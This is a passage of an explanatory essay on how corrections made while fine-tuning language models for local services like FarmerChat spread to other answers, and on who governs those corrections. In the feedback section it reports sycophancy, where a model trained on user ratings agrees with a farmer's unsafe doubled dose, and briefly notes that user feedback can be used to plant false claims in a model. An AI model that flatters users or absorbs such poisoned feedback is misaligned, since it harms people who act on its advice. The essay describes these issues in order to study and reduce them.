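Researchers have long known that training a neural network on new material can damage what it learned before. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured this with simple questions, such as what a country's capital is. They trained a small model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before the training.

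Accuracy on those other facts rose to 93% while the model got used to the question format, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. When the researchers trained it only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the unfamiliar facts caused the loss rather than fine-tuning itself.

In a further experiment, the researchers invented places with realistic names and taught the model, for example, that "Bergadena" is in Greece. The model then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. This fits the formula, since the model probably uses many of the same weights for names that resemble each other. Local corrections often contain such names, because the names of new pesticides, crop varieties and villages tend to sound like existing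 ones.

The best remedy in the study was self-distillation, a method dating from 2016. The developer trains the model briefly on familiar facts, freezes a copy, and then penalises the model during the rest of training when its output differs from the copy's. This cut the loss of old knowledge to about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty. However, the developer has to run the copy throughout the rest of training, and the method probably preserves some old mistakes too.

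LoRA, which FarmerChat's developers used, protected the old facts much less. Its additions are easy to remove, but the model's answers can still get worse while the additions are in place.

Ordinary training data may do less harm than this experiment suggests. When the model was trained on 15,000 general instructions, its factual accuracy fell 7.4 points below its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it had started. After FarmerChat's GPT-4o Mini was trained on the reviewed answers, the share of its output that was relevant to the question fell from 94.4% to 87.5%. The longer answers may explain part of this modest loss.

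### Unfamiliar facts and invented answers

Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model invent answers about things it hasn't learned. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that models gave more false answers as the share of new facts in the training data rose. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that as soon as models learned facts about particular people, they also began to give overconfident answers about people they had not been trained on.

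One explanation is that the training examples always contain an answer. If every approved reply in Bihar names a product and a dose, the model may learn to do the same for any crop, including one it has no information about. The experiment with random codes is evidence against this being the main cause of forgetting, because the model also learned to answer in that experiment but forgot almost nothing. The explanation could still account for errors on questions the model could never answer.

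Later work has tried to limit the damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a few familiar facts late in training made models invent facts less often. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, went further and removed the unfamiliar facts. They split each training answer into claims and, before training the model, asked it about each claim in five different ways. They then cut the claims it couldn't reproduce consistently, about a fifth of the factual claims in total.

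They then asked the trained model for biographies of 500 people. The evidence supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% for a model given ordinary training. But the trained model refused 252 of the requests, while the ordinary model refused four, and it made half as many supported claims. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had invented things, so many of the refusals were probably right.

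This method works poorly for local knowledge. If a reviewer adds a pesticide newly approved in Bihar, the model can't recall it, so the filter removes the fact the reviewer wanted to add. The results better support putting such facts in a knowledge base and training the model only on facts it can recall but tends to leave out.

### A changed fact with unchanged consequences

Sometimes a correction doesn't spread to related questions. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer that India has banned paraquat. The model may still recommend Gramoxone, a brand of paraquat, or include it in a weeding calendar. It may use such different weights to answer questions about law and about weeds that training on one hardly affects the other.

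Researchers who edit facts in models call the changes that should follow from an edit *ripple effects*. Before 2025, editing methods often changed the fact but few of its consequences. Current models that reason step by step may do better, because they can first write down that Gramoxone contains paraquat and then apply the ban. They will miss that the ban applies if they don't check the ingredient.

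A knowledge base has a similar weakness. A search for "weeds in tea" may not find a notice that mentions only paraquat, so the notice should also list the brand names. The tool that engineers tested at Bosch addresses this problem by drafting changes to related entries. For any important correction, a reviewer could also write five questions whose answers should change and five whose answers should not. This takes perhaps half an hour and can show whether the correction affects too few answers or too many.

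### The same question in two languages

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that a model's answers reflect the culture associated with the language of the question, so a farmer in Bihar who asks a question in Hindi may get a different answer from a neighbour who asks it in English. After the researchers translated all the answers into English, another model could still match most of them to the culture of the original language.

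*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) looked for the cause inside three models. Their answers shifted towards the country most strongly associated with the language, so a user in Madrid who asked a question in Spanish might get an answer about Mexico without having mentioned it. Some exceptions favoured English or the United States.

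Neither study involved training a model on corrections, but together they suggest that a correction Bihar's reviewers write in Hindi might spread most easily to answers for farmers in other Hindi-speaking states, where different rules may apply. The same correction might have less effect on the answer to a Bihar farmer who writes in English. FarmerChat's reviewers know both languages, but the published experiments focused on English questions, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

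A developer can ask the same question in every supported language, stating the district each time, and compare the answers. The dose should be the same in every language, but suggesting different recipes for the harvest may serve users well.

### Who gives feedback and what they reward

When biased feedback causes errors elsewhere, they are harder to notice because no single correction looks wrong. Suppose a service has 800 male and 200 female users, and 10% of the men rate an answer but only 2% of the women do. The developer gets 80 ratings from men and four from women, so women, who are a fifth of the users, supply about a twentieth of the feedback.

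Counting each woman's rating five times would restore the numerical balance. But each of the four women would then represent 50 others, so one unusual opinion could shift the result considerably. Asking more women would be better, although it costs more. Collecting records of ordinary practice instead doesn't avoid bias, since PreA copied the omissions of hurried doctors from such records. A majority vote can hide the smaller group's views.

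Raters' own ideas of a proper answer can also affect how a model responds. Before any training, Qwen3-4B, built by a Chinese company, matched Chinese respondents worse than either of the other models did. It gave fairly religious answers for people who are mostly not religious. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that people who rated its answers during development considered low scores for God disrespectful. They didn't test this, and the model's small size is another possible cause.

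Users also tend to reward answers that agree with them, and a model trained on their ratings can become *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) cites the company's disclosure about sycophancy as an example of the risks found in learning from user feedback.

A farmer who plans to spray twice the dose on the label might ask an AI system whether that is all right. If it says yes, the farmer may give the answer a thumbs-up within seconds, but the damage to the crop appears weeks later and the ratings never reflect it. If users reward agreement on many subjects, agreement is the one thing all the rewarded answers have in common. By the formula, training then strengthens agreement everywhere, including in answers to people who never rated anything.

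A simple test is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion, and count how often the advice changes. Developers could also ask for ratings after the harvest, though fewer farmers would reply by then and the weather would have affected the result. Advisers who rate answers without seeing the user's opinion are probably a better check on facts, but users can better judge whether the advice is clear and affordable.

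User feedback can also be abused to plant false claims in a model, as Hillel and colleagues showed.

### Separate knowledge bases

The surest way to stop a correction from spreading through a model's weights is to leave it out of training. For example, FarmerChat's natural-farming rule for Andhra Pradesh limits searches there to the state's own documents, and a text added for that state can't change an answer in Bihar. One of the project's experts told Dennison and colleagues, "We would never even call the general knowledge base." The advice has to follow the guidelines of local agriculture departments because they are binding on farmers.

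The main drawback of keeping a separate collection for each state is the staff time it takes, since staff must copy any general improvement into all of them. Singh and colleagues suggest reducing this work with a shared core of basic farming facts and a regional layer for approved products, planting calendars and soils. Someone then has to decide where each fact belongs, and a regional fact placed in the shared core by mistake reaches every region at once.

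The rule also covers only what the system searches. If the state's documents don't mention a pest, the model may still recommend a chemical treatment it learned about in training. The developer could check this by asking 100 questions that the documents don't cover and counting how many answers recommend chemicals. The system also needs the right location, because a farmer who registered a phone in one state and rents land in another could get the wrong state's rules.

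### Separate adapters

When a developer does need to train, each region can have its own *adapter*, a small set of added weights such as a LoRA, while the main model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues built one adapter for each culture and a *router* that selects one based on the question, or none if there is no match. When they instead trained a single adapter on all the same data, performance dropped.

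The router chose the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks, but it did less well on spam, which has fewer cultural clues. It may also be less accurate for farming. The tasks were in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish, so the language often indicated the culture. Language would be little help in telling Bihar from a neighbouring state where people also write in Hindi. A farming service should use the farmer's registered district instead of guessing from the text.

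Each adapter needs its own training data, about 1,000 examples per culture in this system, and the developer has to retrain them all when the main model changes. Separate adapters also prevent one culture's data from improving results for another. American data improved Bielik's match with Slovaks, who would have lost that benefit if the Americans had had their own adapter. Adapters also can't help with a question that involves two places, such as which pesticide a grower in Bihar may use on rice for export to Europe. Zhang and colleagues didn't test tasks that mix cultures.

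### Tests on other regions before release

Before releasing a model with new corrections from Bihar, the developer can test it on questions from Kenya and everywhere else it operates. The developer should keep each region's results separate, because the Bielik experiment showed that an average can hide a loss.

Small tests miss rare damage. Ruling out damage to more than 1% of answers takes about 300 questions for each region, by the same rule of thumb that tells a team when it can stop checking every answer. A developer serving ten regions would have to check 3,000 answers before every release. Software can reduce the work by comparing the old and new answers and sending only those that differ in substance to a local reviewer. The developer can also save work by starting with the questions most at risk. According to the formula, these are the ones that resemble the correction, so the developer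 should test questions about rice pests in Kenya before questions about goat feed.

FarmerChat's results show why the questions also need sorting by topic. Its trained model averaged an F1 of 61.1% on irrigation but only 22.7% on when to harvest vegetables. But the analysis split 211 questions among 19 combinations of crop and topic, or about 11 each, so chance may explain part of the gap.

Someone in Kenya also has to know the right answers. Local reviewers' time is expensive, and they would spend it checking a change meant to help farmers in another country. Even a large test covers only the subjects its writers thought to include.

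### Sources, expiry dates and rollback

FarmerChat's team records every scoring decision and links each synthetic fact to its source. When a source document changes, the team can find the facts that came from it and review them again. Keeping this record takes little work if the software creates it when the reviewer makes the correction, but a lot if someone has to reconstruct it later.

Knowing the source of a fact doesn't necessarily tell a reviewer where the fact applies. For example, a manual from a national institute may describe trials in one district. The reviewer should therefore record the place, crop and season as well as the source. Once a model has been trained on the fact, this record remains only in the training file, so the developer can trace the training example but can't be sure that it caused a particular answer.

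Expiry dates prompt reviewers to recheck facts that were right when approved but may since have become outdated. Singh and colleagues note that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance to chemicals change in cycles of one to three years, and that their system doesn't yet account for this. If a tenth of FarmerChat's 110,723 facts concerned pesticides and each expired after two years, reviewers would have to recheck about 5,500 a year. That seems manageable for a funded project, but not for one that relies on volunteers.

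An entry can become wrong before its expiry date, as every recommendation of paraquat did when India banned it. Once an entry expires, the model may answer from what it learned in training, so the system should send those questions to an adviser until someone renews the entry. For facts stored in the model's weights, an expiry date is only a reminder to retrain.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. In a knowledge base, it can take minutes and affect only one entry. Rolling back a fine-tuned model also removes its other recent corrections, and the developer has to keep every released version to make it possible. Separate adapters make rollback easier, because the developer can remove a bad update for Bihar without affecting the adapter for Kenya.

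Rolling back to an earlier version may bring back worse faults. If the team fixes a mistake about rice by restoring a model from before the paraquat ban, the old model could start recommending paraquat again. It is safer to test the old version against today's rules before restoring it, and to block the faulty advice in the meantime. Rollback also doesn't help a farmer who has already bought the wrong product. To warn that farmer, the service needs a record of who received the advice and a way to send another message before the farmer sprays.

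## Who decides what happens to the corrections?

Someone must have the authority to order a rollback. In most of the services described so far, that person works for the organisation that runs the chatbot, as do the people who choose which corrections to use, so reviewers can influence the service a great deal but don't control any part of it.

### Decisions before and after a review

The choice of reviewers decides much of the outcome before anyone reads an answer. Petti, Claus and colleagues, in *COACT*, a guide to building language technology with its future users, warn that projects often end up working with intermediaries because marginalised people are harder to reach. They add that every community has its own disagreements and power structures. Even one of their success stories, the African mobile money service M-PESA, began with workshops for banks, microfinance organisations, regulators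 and technology suppliers, with no ordinary customers listed among the participants. M-PESA now has 51 million customers, so the omission evidently didn't prevent it from succeeding.

Someone then has to accept or reject each correction. A senior surgeon made the final decision on what entered CataractBot's knowledge base, and a senior agronomist settles the larger disputes at FarmerChat. This makes sense for doses and drug names, but less so for disputes about whether advice is affordable or respectful, because the senior expert may know less about that than the person who complained.

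Reviewers often can't tell what became of their work. If a later answer looks right, the developer may have used the correction, or the model may have produced the answer by chance. A short message explaining how the team used the correction, or why they rejected it, would take little effort. Partnership on AI's voluntary *Guidance for Inclusive AI* recommends that companies tell participants before they start what they can and cannot influence, and explain afterwards how they will use what participants said. Companies still set those limits internally.

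A service needs a second person to hear appeals, because an appeal is of little use if it goes back to the person who made the decision. The right to withdraw a correction is also less useful once a model has trained on that correction, because the effect remains in the model until the next retraining.

Writing about Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, Chang (2026) argues in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* that a community should have a say in who may collect its language, which errors matter and who may reuse the results. Chang warns that participation can stay consultative "without enforceable decision rights". Chang also proposes that, when data and models are equally good, more of the culturally serious errors will be found and fixed if the community has real authority over corrections. This is plausible but untested. A test could have two groups of Hakka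 speakers review the same system for the same pay, with the developer required to act on one group's corrections and free to ignore the other's. Other Hakka speakers would then count the remaining errors.

### Binding terms for a radio archive

A New Zealand agreement shows what a binding role looks like. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) describes how the public broadcaster gave Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that builds speech recognition, access to archive recordings. The access came with four conditions:

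- Nobody may make money from it.
- It covers only material that has already been broadcast and carries no restrictions.
- Any rebroadcast or reuse must be one that the parties have agreed to.
- A review must check whether the tools have improved on dialect and on accurate transcription, especially of names no longer in use.

Suppose a Māori speaker at RNZ notices that the software has replaced a settlement's old name with a common word, and corrects the transcript.

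| Decision | If RNZ could only advise | Under the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| May the developer profit from the recording? | The developer decides | No |
| May it give the recording to another company? | The developer decides, perhaps after asking | Only if the parties have agreed to that use |
| Does anyone check old names and dialect? | RNZ can ask for a check | The check is compulsory |
| Does the correction go into the next version? | The developer decides | The developer still decides, but the check may reveal that the name is still wrong |

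RNZ therefore has a firm say over the recordings and a weaker one over the software. The fourth condition requires a review but sets no pass mark. To make the speaker's verdict binding, the two organisations could agree that Te Hiku won't release a new version until that version transcribes a list of old names correctly. The rights belong to institutions, so a family that recognises a grandfather's voice in the archive would have to persuade RNZ or Te Hiku to act for it.

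### Why people have more say above the base model

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) ask where in an AI system a binding role is realistic. A foundation model, or base model, is a large general model that others adapt to their own purposes. The researchers examined attempts to involve the public in shaping these models by having people rate answers, write rules or red-team the models. Nearly all of these attempts consulted people or included them in discussions but left the decisions to the developer. Suresh and colleagues call this limit the *participatory ceiling* and give two reasons for it.

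Companies have little incentive to share control. They answer to shareholders, tend to deny liability for what others do with their models, and may see a community board as a source of public criticism.

The other reason is that a base model is meant to work for everybody, so its developers ask people for principles that apply everywhere, but people know most about their own circumstances. This would be a problem even if every company were generous. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher who has to decide whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions". The same teacher could say much more about the risks of a particular tutoring program in a particular classroom.

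They therefore propose two layers on top of the base model. The *subfloor* serves one field, such as health care, and holds shared data, fine-tuned models, audits and rules. A non-profit, a union or a local government would own it. The *surface* is a particular tool in a particular place.

In the medical example, clinics want software that transcribes consultations. Patient organisations in different communities collect recordings of their own dialects and accents, name the risks that worry them, such as the treatment of Black mothers, and use the pooled recordings to fine-tune a shared speech model. Each clinic's patients and staff then decide whether they want the software used in consultations and, if they do, test it on local cases. No clinic has to collect every dialect itself, which would help with the shortage of reviewers that arises when a service divides them by place and crop.

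An organized group can also bargain with the company that develops a model. One writer who objects to a model trained on their articles has almost no leverage. In one example of collective bargaining, a media workers' union assembles its members' work into a dataset for licensing and demands that developers pay for the work or remove it.

All the examples are hypothetical, but the team based them on existing uses of language models and discussed each with an expert in the field. The general argument is convincing because it fits how local services already work. FarmerChat's reviewers, for example, can change what farmers in Bihar read next month, but they have no comparable influence over GPT-4o Mini.

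### What the owner of the base model keeps

The obvious objection is that a community's corrections depend on a model someone else owns. The owner can raise the price, change how the model handles a subject, or retire it, which would immediately make the community's adapters useless.

Suresh and colleagues accept much of this. They compare the base model's owner to an app store, which can shut out any app that breaks its rules. They don't think publishing a model's weights solves the problem, since few institutions can afford to run a very large model. They also warn that a subfloor covering something as broad as the whole English language could become as centralised as the companies. Having three layers also makes it harder to establish who is responsible when a chatbot harms someone.

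How much power the owner keeps depends partly on what the community stores outside the model. The community can move approved texts, test questions and reviewed answers to a new model with modest effort. Published weights also help more than Suresh and colleagues acknowledge, because an owner can't take back a copy that a community has already downloaded. Some models are small enough to run locally, including one that KrishokTech tested. But the owner keeps control of the original training, so if reviewers in Bihar corrected ten thousand answers in their own layer, the base model would still give everyone else the old answers.

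Later work has kept that division. Mukamakuza and Kato, in *A Participatory Governance Framework for Culturally Adaptive LLM Personalization*, a 2026 workshop paper, propose a system in which stakeholders could reject a dataset, trigger retraining or require the use of local languages. The base weights stay the same for everyone. Each answer also gets a score:

$$\text{DHS} = \alpha D + \beta A + \gamma I - \delta H$$

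*D* measures the diversity of viewpoints, *A* the fit with local culture, *I* the share of references to minorities and *H* the harm. The system withholds or rewrites any answer that scores below a threshold.

Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for *D*, 0.4 for *A*, 0.7 for *I* and 0.1 for *H*, and the threshold is 0.5. If α is 0.4, β and γ are both 0.3 and δ is 1, the total is 0.59 and users see the answer. If α and γ are both 0.2, β is 0.6 and δ stays at 1, the total is 0.46 and users don't see it. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide whether users see an answer. The paper gives this power to a governance board in one passage and to stakeholders in general in another, and it has no rule for settling disputes between them.

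Communities also contribute to a shared part of the system in proportion to their participation and the quality of their data. If participation alone counted, a community that supplied 50 of 1,000 contributions would have 5% of the influence, so small groups might have little say in the shared part.

Mukamakuza and Kato report that community satisfaction rose from 52% to 87%, but the results come from simulations and are labelled hypothetical in one chart's caption. They also state that adding governance improved performance further, but they give no separate figures for the system without it. The paper is useful as a list of powers a panel might have, but it isn't evidence that those powers work.

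### Unpaid work and the appearance of consent

A more basic criticism is that reviewers give away knowledge that makes a product more valuable, while the company keeps the proceeds. Suresh and colleagues cite Sloane and colleagues, who distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Training a model on people's data without consent or pay treats participation as work, and holding a single focus group treats it as consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the community helps decide whether to build the system at all.

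Consultation can also turn into participation washing, when a company presents a workshop as the community's consent even though everyone in the room objected.

The debate over sign language shows why the charge is hard to answer with an hourly fee. Dalton-Reedy (2026), in *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language*, reports that Deaf advocates want community oversight of AI that produces signs. Catherine Greenwood, who chairs the New Zealand Sign Language Board, sees very high risks in using such tools in hospitals and courts, and asks whether their makers include Deaf people and use the right signs. The advocates also fear for jobs. A Deaf teacher who corrects an AI's signs makes the tool safer, but may also help it replace the teacher's own lessons.

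Payment is still the minimum that contributors should receive. Partnership on AI advises companies to budget for participants' time and for costs such as travel, internet data and childcare. It also suggests *data dividends*, which give contributors a share of the later benefits. These shares may be small: if a dataset earns $100,000 a year and the contract returns a tenth of that to the 200 speakers who contributed, each receives $50 a year. Some communities might prefer to put the $10,000 in a common fund, where it could pay for a term of language classes.

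Another reply is to change who controls the data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. Unlike individual consent forms, they treat data about Indigenous peoples as a collective matter. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports a similar view from the technologist Amber Craig. Craig describes information as a living *taonga*, or treasure, with its own life force, genealogy and sacred restrictions. Craig thinks people look after it rather than own it, and that it should stay in Māori hands. On this view, paying an elder for a recording doesn't entitle the buyer to use it however they like.

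These principles don't settle who speaks for the collective. A tribal council, a family and a younger speaker may want different things from the same recording, and a company can choose to deal with whichever is most willing.

People can also refuse to use a model or contribute to one. Suresh and colleagues want each clinic or newsroom to be free to decide against using a model, and Partnership on AI advises companies to let participants leave easily. But Chang suggests that when AI works badly in a minority language, speakers who would have used that language switch to the dominant one, so a community that keeps its recordings from every developer may protect them and still lose some everyday use of the language. Refusing is easier when the community can build its own tools.

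### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a charity that belongs collectively to five *iwi* (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, is the best-documented example here of a community doing so. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how the charity worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, to create Kaituhi, an automatic transcription tool for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Te Hiku Media then developed a synthetic Māori voice and began Papa Reo, a project meant to let smaller Indigenous communities make their own speech tools.

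Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika's *Kaitiakitanga License* sets the terms for using Kaituhi. Whoever submits a recording remains its guardian (*kaitiakitanga* means guardianship) and decides, according to the customs that apply to it, whether colleagues may see it and whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. A family could have a grandmother's stories transcribed, correct the names and keep both the stories and the corrections out of training. Many commercial services also let customers opt out of training, but under this licence the decision is supposed to follow custom as well as the customer's wishes. A cousin who objects would have to rely on custom to be heard, because the licence makes the person who submitted the recording its guardian.

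Te Hiku controls the data but is not financially independent. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* records the state's 2019 investment in Papa Reo, a seven-year project, so that funding should be ending about now. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a page by Te Hiku's government funder, MBIE, lists a newer Te Hiku project to analyse climate research in Māori and English. Te Hiku's news service also shares up to $850,000 of public funding with a national news hub, according to Te Māngai Pāho's *News current affairs reo first tikanga led and Maori based*. If the government stopped paying, the work would probably slow down, but the recordings would stay with their guardians.

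Te Hiku shows that a community organisation can build useful AI and keep control of what goes into it. To test whether this control also makes the transcriptions more accurate, researchers could give Te Hiku's tool and a large company's model the same recordings and have local speakers mark the transcripts. The recordings should come from several regions, including some outside the far north, because the five tribes that own Te Hiku don't represent every dialect.

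### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that own base models have also asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic used the votes of about 1,000 American adults to choose principles for an experimental model. Suresh and colleagues object that Anthropic's developers dropped divisive statements, such as those on whether the model should put individual or collective good first. The exercise had less effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

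In 2023, OpenAI funded a set of experiments in public input called "Democratic Inputs to AI". Suresh and colleagues found that many of the resulting projects gave no explicit guidance on how to use their findings. In August 2025, the company published a more direct exercise, in which about 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to contested questions. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI rewrote some passages and declined to change others.

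A random sample of 1,000 people can measure the share who support a rule to within about three percentage points, so the number of participants is not the main weakness. But a language group that makes up one in 1,000 of the population would have about one member in that sample, so such a survey is a poor way to find out what the model gets wrong about that group. The companies also chose the questions and decided which results to adopt. They could make the process more binding by promising in advance either to adopt any change that two-thirds of participants in every region support or to publish their reasons for refusing.

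### What European law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight, but the duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026.

| Duty | Applies from | What affected people get |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Information |
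| Human oversight of systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Protection by an overseer they don't choose |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| Assessing the effect of certain listed systems on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 | Possible consultation |

The duty to inform users applies whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out. Farming advice is not on the list of high-risk uses, so a European version of FarmerChat would probably be exempt from the oversight duty. A European version of PROMPTS might be covered, because the list includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency.

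Once the oversight rules apply, an organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These people must be able to override the system, and its design must help them stay alert to automation bias. The Act doesn't require any of them to come from the affected community. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption could give some developers a reason to delay improvements.

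The impact assessment comes closest to participatory review. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, it must describe, among other things, the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them and the arrangements for human oversight. The Commission's *Recital 96* page adds that organisations "could involve" representatives of those groups, but this wording leaves the choice to the organisation, and a recital explains a law without creating duties of its own.

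Individuals have some rights over decisions about themselves. EU data protection law lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that this right applies even when a person was involved in the decision, and gives August 2026 as its starting date. The July amendment did not explicitly postpone this right, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. Neither right lets people correct the system for others.

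The amendment also softened the duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must support their staff's understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level, so an employer could meet the duty and still have reviewers who accept fluent but wrong drafts. Another change lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. The amendment states that nobody is obliged to look for these biases in systems that aren't high-risk.
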